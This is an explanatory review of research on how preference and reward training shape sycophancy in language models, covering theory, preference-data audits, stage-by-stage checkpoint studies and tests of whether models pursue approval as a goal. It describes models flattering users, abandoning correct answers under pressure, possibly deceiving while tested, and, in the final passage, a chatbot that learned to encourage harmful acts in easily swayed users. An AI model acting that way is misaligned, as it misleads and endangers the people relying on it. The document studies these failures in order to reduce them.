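In the general case, Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting response. If the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the learned reward favors agreement on average if and only if this average is positive. If it can't, the reward still favors agreement as long as the bias is large enough compared with the model's error. The average can be negative even when raters pick agreement most of the time, because they might prefer most agreeing responses only mildly but reject a few very firmly. The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and a perfectly fitted reward model,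 and no company has either.

Researchers had found signs of such a bias well before the GPT-4o update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to predict which response the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favored truthful responses, other things being equal.

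Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, with 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. The test favored the sycophantic answers, because the plain corrections had no explanation and the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

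A more recent audit at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker bias. It used an AI grader to measure how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

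Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. That seems right about people in general, but it doesn't rule out the reward as a cause of flattery. The 60% example shows how far training can magnify a modest bias, and the researchers didn't train any models on the datasets they audited. The average also hides some large differences. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favor of agreement in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even when most users in a dataset are right, a model might learn from it that agreement itself earns reward.

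Thumbs clicks may favor agreement more than the judgments of hired raters do. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favor agreement either because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. They did not test this, but the person who clicks ChatGPT's thumbs buttons is normally the one who wrote the prompt. The Meta audit gives the conjecture only mixed support. Chatbot Arena voters, who are real users, favored agreement with invalid moral claims much more than the crowdworkers who played users for Anthropic. Across all claims, however, the crowdworkers' data had the larger gap in favor of agreement.

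Raters may not be the only source of bias in the reward. Developers build reward models from language models, and in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found significant differences in values among ten leading open reward models. If reward models can also inherit a bias toward agreement from the language models they are built on, better raters would not remove all of it.

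### Does the reward predict the drift?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on three public reward models, DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B, which range from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came from a test set that Sharma and colleagues built from factual question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising. In others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the scores the reward models gave them.

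Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, correction mostly earned the higher reward, so the theory predicts that stronger optimization on those prompts would make a model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. Like reward training, this favors high-reward responses, but it doesn't change the model. If a model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response outscores every correction, the best of four responses will agree 76% of the time. In the experiment, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell with N on prompts where it had favored correction.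 They plot these changes but don't report their size in numbers, so the result is much better evidence for the predicted direction than for any claim about how much sycophancy reward training adds.

The researchers also compared two public versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that the one with reward training was more sycophantic. This comparison is closer to what companies do, but it is less controlled, because the researchers had not trained that version themselves with the rewards they had measured.

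Differences in style may have skewed the measurements. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, one to support the user and the other to put accuracy first. The reward models' preferences may therefore partly reflect a warm or confident tone rather than agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor examples of a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue.

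Another problem is that a reward model might favor the user's answer only because it can't identify the correct one. To avoid this, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When they then added a wrong suggestion from the user, the five reward models they tested favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. The lowest rate belonged to one of the newer models and the highest to the oldest, so there has been some progress.

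Results from actual training are mixed. When Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 during reward training, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and more often repeated their mistakes about who had written a poem. Yet best-of-N sampling with the same preference model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat such mistakes. Some sycophancy also existed before the reward training began. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports a clearer increase in mathematics, where preference training with a method called SimPO led to more sycophantic failures.

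Under the theorem, sycophancy can rise or fall depending on the reward and the starting model's tendencies. Once someone has measured the reward, the theorem gives a testable prediction, which held in the best-of-N test. So it is reasonable to believe that approval signals can cause sycophancy in the way Bengio and LawZero suppose. It is still unknown how much of the sycophancy in a product like ChatGPT comes from these signals.

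### Subtracting agreement from the reward

If the trouble lies in the reward, a company could try to correct the reward and keep the training. Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty. On prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y), so a response loses λ points if it agrees. They set λ to the smallest value that stops training from increasing agreement:

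λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the worked example, λ is 1, so the penalty cancels the whole advantage of agreement and the agreement rate stays at 30% however hard the company trains. Where the reward already favors correction, λ is 0 and the penalty changes nothing. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model did, the one trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary reward training would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what else the training taught, at least as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

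In principle, then, a developer can repair reward training without abandoning it. But the repair only stops training from making sycophancy worse, so a model that starts out agreeing with 30% of false beliefs still agrees with 30% of them. Reducing that share requires a larger penalty, which moves the model further from the original result. The developer also needs training prompts with known false beliefs and a reliable way to detect agreement. Detection is hard because a response can endorse a view through tone or selective framing, and training may produce responses that please the user but escape the detector.

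Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and got less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can shift the pressure onto other features correlated with it. For instance, a chatbot penalized for endorsing a false theory might praise the user's originality instead. Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy from reward models by deleting the direction in the models' activations that corresponded to agreement with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem.

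Replacing human raters with AI judges would not necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, using grading instructions that another model had written for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views. The trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasized such a value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected them to cause problems. Still, it shows that a reward can favor agreement even when it isn't based on human approval.

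The best practical evidence that training can reduce sycophancy comes from GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

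GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the new signal, just as the April episode didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs clicks. But they show that a company can keep using reward training and still greatly reduce sycophancy. OpenAI still relied on user preferences to train the router, the component that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a question.

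This weakens the case for removing reward altogether, at least for flattery. Bengio and LawZero could reply that a penalty works only against a fault that someone has thought to measure. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it in its release process.

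## Sycophancy before and after reward training

Shapira and colleagues proved that reward training can amplify a model's tendency to agree with users, but their theorem assumes the tendency already exists. LawZero's argument is strongest if approval signals also created that tendency. Since 2022, researchers have checked this by testing the same model at each stage of its training, but for most of that time they have disagreed about the result.

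### An early dispute over base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models agree with a user's stated opinions. Each question began with an invented biography, such as that of Mark, a researcher in natural language processing who says that work on interpreting AI models is important, and then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. A model with no tendency to side with the user would match the user's view about half the time. Anthropic's largest models did so much more often, even before any reward training. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn to agree from internet discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward training on human feedback neither added to this agreement nor removed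 it.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found this strange, because nothing in the prompt tells a base model that the assistant shares Mark's opinions. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and got very different results. The base models were near chance (53.7% for davinci, the largest original GPT-3 model), while two later post-trained models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. Perez asked whether a difference in scoring explained the discrepancy, and someone else noticed that the prompt was missing a few of Anthropic's words. Neither correction changed much, and davinci reached only 56.7% with the missing words added.

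Another suspicion was that Anthropic's "zero steps" model was not a pure base model. Before reward training, Anthropic sometimes trained a model to behave as though it had just read fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. A model prepared this way might well infer that polite assistants agree with people. But nostalgebraist had already asked Perez, who said the paper used no such preparation. The two companies' base models apparently behaved differently, and outsiders could not find out why.

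OpenAI's results didn't clearly show that reward training causes sycophancy either. Two models agreed with users more than 90% of the time, but only one of them had gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had fine-tuned the other by the same method as an older model of similar size, which agreed 60% of the time. nostalgebraist guessed that the company had used different feedback data for the two.

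### Three open models, stage by stage

A few developers now publish checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Three studies from October and November 2026 use checkpoints to look for the origin of sycophancy. One of them, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), follows SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

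All three models go through similar training stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to imitate sample answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. SmolLM3 uses a variant of DPO. Finally, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through a round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

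Yang and colleagues ran three tests at each stage:

- The factual test asks math and medical questions and pushes back when the model is right. The rebuttals insist on a specific wrong answer, sometimes with a fabricated citation, and arrive either after the model's answer or together with the question.
- The opinion test uses Perez's biographies.
- The social test measures how often a model validates users emotionally, avoids giving them direct guidance, or accepts their framing of a situation.

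The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
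| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

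The 92% figure includes whatever sycophancy the base model already had, and a score of 50 on the opinion test is neutral, so the increases during training are more informative. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 21.4 points from base to final model, including 12.7 from supervised fine-tuning and 7.2 from preference training. OLMo 3's rose by 21.9 points, 11.7 of them from the last round of reinforcement learning. So reward can increase agreement with users' opinions late in training, apparently even when the reward doesn't depend on what people like.

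Supervised fine-tuning most clearly affects validation, the closest of these measures to flattery. One part of the social test uses Reddit posts by people whom other readers judged to be in the wrong. OLMo 3 validated 5% of these people as a base model, 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. Human respondents validated 7%. Many of the base model's answers were incoherent, but the rate was only about 20% even among the coherent ones. By contrast, the base models already accepted the user's framing in 80–86% of open-ended requests for advice, compared with 63% for humans.

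### Why the same push flips one answer and not another

On the factual test, all three base models were more sycophantic than their post-trained versions. This does not establish that post-training makes models harder to influence, because a model can also change its answer less often if it was more confident in its initial answer.

Suppose a model chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, and its odds of giving the right answer are divided by 7.4 whenever the user says the wrong one is correct. On one question, the model gives the right answer a probability of 73%. After the user's remark, this falls to 27%, and the model switches answers. On another question, the probability falls from 98% to 88%, so the model keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would detect the remark's influence only on the first question, even though it was equally strong on both.

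Yao and colleagues measure the two quantities separately. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities before the suggestion and p its probabilities afterward. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer a over the suggested answer x, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

push = gap₀ − [log p(a) − log p(x)]

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. In the example, the push is 2 for both questions, while gap₀ is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

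The same arithmetic can make comparisons between training stages misleading. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 on 60 questions and a gap of 4 on another 40, so a push of 2 flips 60% of its answers. Post-training then multiplies every gap by five and doubles the push to 4. The smallest gap is now 5, so no answers flip and sycophancy seems to have disappeared, even though the user has twice as much influence.

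Something like this happens in real models. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (built on the Llama base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and varied who made the wrong suggestion and how confidently. Post-training made the models' leads two to twenty times larger but changed accuracy on most of the sets by only a few points. A plain "I think the answer is B" pushed loosely and firmly held answers by fairly similar amounts, so whether the answer changed depended mostly on the lead.

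*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found much the same in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. On identical questions, post-training reduced the share of flipped answers from 23.3% to 16.3%, mainly by increasing the right answer's lead. Relative to the spread of each model's own leads, the post-trained models were not detectably harder to move. The flip rate also did not fall reliably in small models. In six of the 23 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model was less robust, and five of those six pairs had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

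The push already exists in base models, all of which gave more weight to some sources than to others, for example to a professor over a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each line of models on each set of questions. The base model and its released descendant favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

However, "deference" may be too strong a word for this. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, even though it doesn't endorse B. In base models, the professor's endorsement added only about one unit of push beyond that mention. Post-training increased this difference to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama models. Pretraining seems to produce a weak tendency to weigh other people's claims, which some companies'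 post-training strengthens considerably.

The claim that base models readily defer to users conflicts with *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that four of five base models almost never followed misleading cues. OLMo-2 followed them on 5.3% of the questions it could answer as a base model and on 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Differences in firmness can't explain the low base-model rates, since a base model with small leads should flip more easily. The cues were different (only one of the seven was a user's suggested answer, and others included misleading sample questions), but Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast across all of them. The claim should be treated with some doubt until someone runs both sets of prompts on the same checkpoints.

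### Giving way when the user objects

The results are different when the user objects to an answer the model has already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which offers no argument or alternative answer. The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models gave way more than half the time on their least firmly held answers.

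This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu-3 it was strongest at that point, and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. The effect of preference training on giving way evidently varies, even among models of similar size.

Objections were much more effective when they named an alternative answer. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they knew when it accompanied the question, and on 61–100% when it came after they had answered. OLMo-2 abandoned all the answers it had been most confident in. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would change its answer less often when it had been more confident. Qwen2.5 did show that pattern after post-training, so a chat assistant need not have this fault.

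The type of objection also helps explain why two studies of OLMo 3 got different results. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues compared the same two stages and found an increase of only 3.3 points. Their rebuttals always named a wrong answer, which made even the base model change its answer most of the time. Blank and colleagues used 11 objections that named no answer, such as "That's wrong! Try again." Preference training seems to have made OLMo 3 much more likely to give in to objections that only express displeasure, while those naming a wrong answer already worked well before it.

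### When the behavior appears, and on which questions

The largest of the three studies, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, including 504 from pretraining. Huang and Cai used short moral stories, such as one about a narrator who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", then had a user disagree and measured how likely the model was to change the verdict.

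Models also change verdicts without pressure, so Huang and Cai subtracted the probability of a change after a neutral remark. At the end of its first phase of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B changed the planted verdict 46% of the time when the user only said they had looked at the question again that evening. An opposing opinion added 24 percentage points.

In most of the 30 lines, models yielded to users before post-training began, but the behavior started at different times. For OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps near the end of pretraining, just as its developers began to include instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning raised the effect from 10 to 27 points. Later stages of training could move the effect in either direction. The median change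 between base and final models was 11 points.

OLMo-3 also yielded to a bare "Are you sure?" during pretraining, whereas Yao and colleagues found little of this in base models. The difference probably comes from the study designs. Huang and Cai's test allowed only two verdicts, so an objection to one implied the other, and Yao and colleagues also saw base models yield more on questions with two options. Huang and Cai's models were also defending a verdict they had not chosen.

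Post-training had a more consistent effect on which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in released models from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. On their scale, 0 means a checkpoint's response to pressure adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the pattern perfectly. In the three model lines they followed most closely, pretraining checkpoints never scored above 0.15. In OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning scored 0.39–0.89. Preference training usually determined most of the remaining pattern.

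Two companies can therefore train chat models with different weaknesses from the same base model. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability that Hermes-3 would change its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chat model, built on the same Llama base, the probability rose from 49% to 60%. An average score would hide this difference from anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot will go along with a particular kind of delusion.

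Reinforcement learning changed the pattern less thoroughly when the model had not first been trained on sample answers. Five experimental versions of OLMo-3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and for these the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94. This suggests that training on sample answers and pairs of answers caused much of the change, though the experiments rewarded things like math and code, not pleasing users.

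### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

A base model from 2026 is an imperfect control for the effects of reward training, because its pretraining text may include the output of chatbots that companies had trained on user approval. The base model could learn those chatbots' habits from the text without any reward training.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Qwen2.5 was the exception among Gupta and colleagues' five base models, following misleading cues about one and a half times as often as its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation that their comparison couldn't test. OLMo-3's jump when instruction data was added also fits, although such data could teach a model to follow users even if no chatbot wrote it.

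Apertus is a counterexample, because its pretraining text also included instruction-style sources, yet it yielded little to users before supervised fine-tuning. And contamination can't be the only way base models learn to agree with people. Anthropic trained the models in Perez's study before ChatGPT existed, and Yao and colleagues cite similar findings for large base versions of PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

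Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in OLMo-3 7B's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. These directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the activations of the finished chat model still changed its behavior. A model evidently needs little text to learn what flattery sounds like, and it could easily have learned this from human writing. The finding doesn't show how often a model will flatter users.

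None of these studies ran the direct test, which is to train two base models on text that differs only in whether it includes chatbot output. Contamination is a plausible reason why some recent base models are so sycophantic, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### Sample answers written by other chatbots

The second confound is more serious for Yang and colleagues' conclusion. They acknowledge that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data for the models they studied. If one company trains its chatbot to please users and another developer trains a model to imitate the chatbot's answers, the effect of that training to please would show up in the second model as an effect of supervised fine-tuning.

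Yang and colleagues tried to measure how sycophantic each dataset was by finding a direction in the model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Supervised fine-tuning data scored about as high per example as preference data in two of the three models, and it contained 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four most sycophantic datasets for each model were all from supervised fine-tuning. A Stanford collection of human preferences scored lower than both kinds of data. Chatbots adding sycophancy to the sample answers could explain this, but so could differences in subject and style between the collections.

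An older result supports this. In a quick first run, nostalgebraist tested OpenAI models, including one that had learned from sample answers without reinforcement learning. That model agreed with users just 53% of the time. Imitating sample answers need not create sycophancy, so the content of the answers must matter. But this was one early model on one test.

Blank and colleagues provide the best evidence that sycophancy can pass from one model to another. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the preferred answer always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives better answers, but it abandons correct ones 22.5 times as often when users object. Training only on these pairs raised the rate at which OLMo 3 abandons correct answers to 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred,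 the rate fell to 0.6%.

The preference pairs look harmless. Only 4% of the dataset consists of conversations with several turns, and a search found no example of a model sycophantically giving way. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view in the prompt. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy. A developer who inspected the data for flattery would have found nothing obvious to remove, because sycophancy apparently spreads through many tiny differences between the two models' answers.

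Plain imitation, through supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers, increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones increased it at least as much as DPO. So borrowed sample answers can account for some of the sycophancy that appears at supervised fine-tuning, but Blank and colleagues' result gives no reason to think they account for all of it.

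These details also limit what the three checkpoint studies can show about approval. The larger Qwen model's answer automatically beat the smaller one's, so no user chose between them. GPT-4.1 helped pick the winners for most of the remaining pairs, and a GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3. "Preference training" in these models therefore doesn't mean training on what users liked. If it adds little sycophancy to Tülu 3, that is evidence about this recipe but little evidence of what thumbs-up clicks did to GPT-4o.

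### What reward creates and what it amplifies

In the open models, no major form of sycophancy first appears at preference training. Base models already defer to claims in the prompt, at least weakly, and readily accept the user's framing. Flattery, in the sense of emotional validation, mostly appears with supervised fine-tuning. Giving way to a bare objection is usually rare in base models and common after supervised fine-tuning, though OLMo 3 shows it earlier in Huang and Cai's test. Preference training and later reinforcement learning then strengthen or weaken these behaviors, depending on the recipe. Some of the increases are large, such as OLMo 3's rise of 20 points under bare objections and 11.7 points on the opinion test.

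This counts against the simple version of step 2, in which approval signals create sycophancy in a model that had none. A more modest version still holds, because approval signals can amplify sycophancy from earlier training stages, and they may also have shaped the chatbots whose answers other developers now imitate. It's unclear how much of the sycophancy at supervised fine-tuning comes indirectly from approval signals in this way, and the answer could considerably change the verdict on step 2.

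Brooks's case resembles the forms of sycophancy that appear early in training more than the kind measured by tests of factual resistance. ChatGPT accepted his premise and praised him for it, and he rarely had to talk it out of a correct answer. In open models, those two habits come mainly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so a company could remove every approval signal from its own training and still build a chatbot that encouraged him, especially if it took its sample answers from another company's chatbot. LawZero proposes contextualization to deal with this kind of imitation.

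## Whether approval-trained models pursue approval as a goal

Rewarding a model for user approval can make it agree with people more often even if approval is not one of its goals. LawZero's argument depends on the model having that goal. Bengio and colleagues trace sycophancy to implicit agency, which they write "may not even be detectable through the system's stated outputs". If they are right, neither asking a chatbot about its aims nor counting its flattering replies will settle whether approval is one of its goals.

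### What "it wants approval" could mean

Someone who says that a chatbot wants approval could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Observation that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Training favored approval | The reward, or the choice between versions, gave an advantage to replies that users liked |
| Behavior tracks approval | The model replies differently to people who would approve of different things |
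| The model aims at approval | The model estimates what people will approve of, and its replies follow that estimate even in situations unlike its training |

OpenAI's admission that it rewarded thumbs-up clicks in the GPT-4o update is evidence only of how the model was trained, not of how much that training changed it. Bengio's remark that chatbots became more candid when he lied to them is weak evidence that their behavior tracks approval. Neither is much evidence about whether the models pursue approval as a goal.

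Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once its owner lets it out. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, which they call conditioned deception. Or it may whine to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, as a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining, it probably has only the habit. The equivalent test for a chatbot is whether it keeps agreeing with a user who has visibly stopped liking agreement.

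Whether sycophancy is a habit or a goal affects how easily developers can correct it. Smith and colleagues leave sycophancy out of the deception they want to detect, because developers can measure it in a model's behavior and probably reduce it with ordinary post-training. A model that deceived people strategically, and knew enough about its situation, might behave well while being tested. So if sycophancy is only a habit, the usual cycle of testing and retraining should reduce it, provided that the tests include the situations that trigger it.

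### How to infer a goal from behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed taking an "intentional stance" toward some systems. We assume that the system has beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. This works well for a chess program. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its code, but a strong player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it helps us predict its behavior.

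MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In a simplified version for a single choice, we suppose that a chatbot picks each possible reply with a probability proportional to exp(β × u). Here u is 1 if the user would approve of the reply and 0 otherwise, and β is how strongly the chatbot favors approval. We then choose the β that best predicts the chatbot's actual replies and compare the prediction with a random guess among the n available replies:

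MEG = the highest average, over all β, of log₂ p(reply) − log₂(1/n)

Suppose a chatbot can either agree with a user or correct them, and half the users prefer each reply. A chatbot that gives users the reply they prefer 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Another chatbot agrees with everyone 90% of the time. It scores 0 because it pleases users only half the time, so assuming that it pursues approval predicts its replies no better than a coin toss. But if researchers test it only on users who prefer agreement, it also scores 0.53, and they can't distinguish its habit of agreeing from a goal of winning approval.

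A similar problem arises when a chatbot responds to a cue about what users like rather than to what they actually like. For example, a chatbot might agree 90% of the time with users whose profile describes them as trusting, and correct everyone else 90% of the time. If trusting users always like agreement and other users never do, this chatbot also scores 0.53. Its score drops to 0 if the researchers recruit users whose profiles match their preferences only half the time. A chatbot that detected each person's preference and acted on it 90% of the time would still score 0.53.

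A chatbot with a low score may still be pursuing approval, because it may have misjudged what the user likes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goal-directedness from performance by measuring whether a model uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a goal. It finds that most models do not do so fully. A similar test for approval would first check that the model can predict what a user will like, then check whether it acts on that prediction.

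According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavior alone can in theory reveal an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and can freely design new test environments, and the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly to those environments. No chatbot comes close to behaving this way. Behavioral tests can still show that one explanation is much more likely than another, and the best ones use situations in which a habit and a goal would produce different replies.

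### An experiment with simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained directly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for 28 kinds of conversation, including therapy, booking tickets, trying something risky for the first time and discussing politics.

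The therapy conversations are the closest to Brooks's case, because the chatbot had no tools and could affect the user only through what it wrote. They covered 12 problems, including anger, gambling, drinking and theft. Each prompt began with notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept about the user, such as age, job, history and character. Some notes described users who were easily swayed ("gameable" in the paper), for example because they depended on the chatbot's guidance or considered its advice infallible. Others described independent users who were willing to work on their problem. The user then wrote one message, and the chatbot replied once.

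A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions specified what each type of user liked. In the conversations about overspending, for example, easily swayed users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which made thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, and doesn't require two answers to the same prompt. The updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

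When every user was easily swayed, the chatbot began to encourage drug use, theft and violence within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by reducing the share of easily swayed users to 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while treating the other 98% appropriately.

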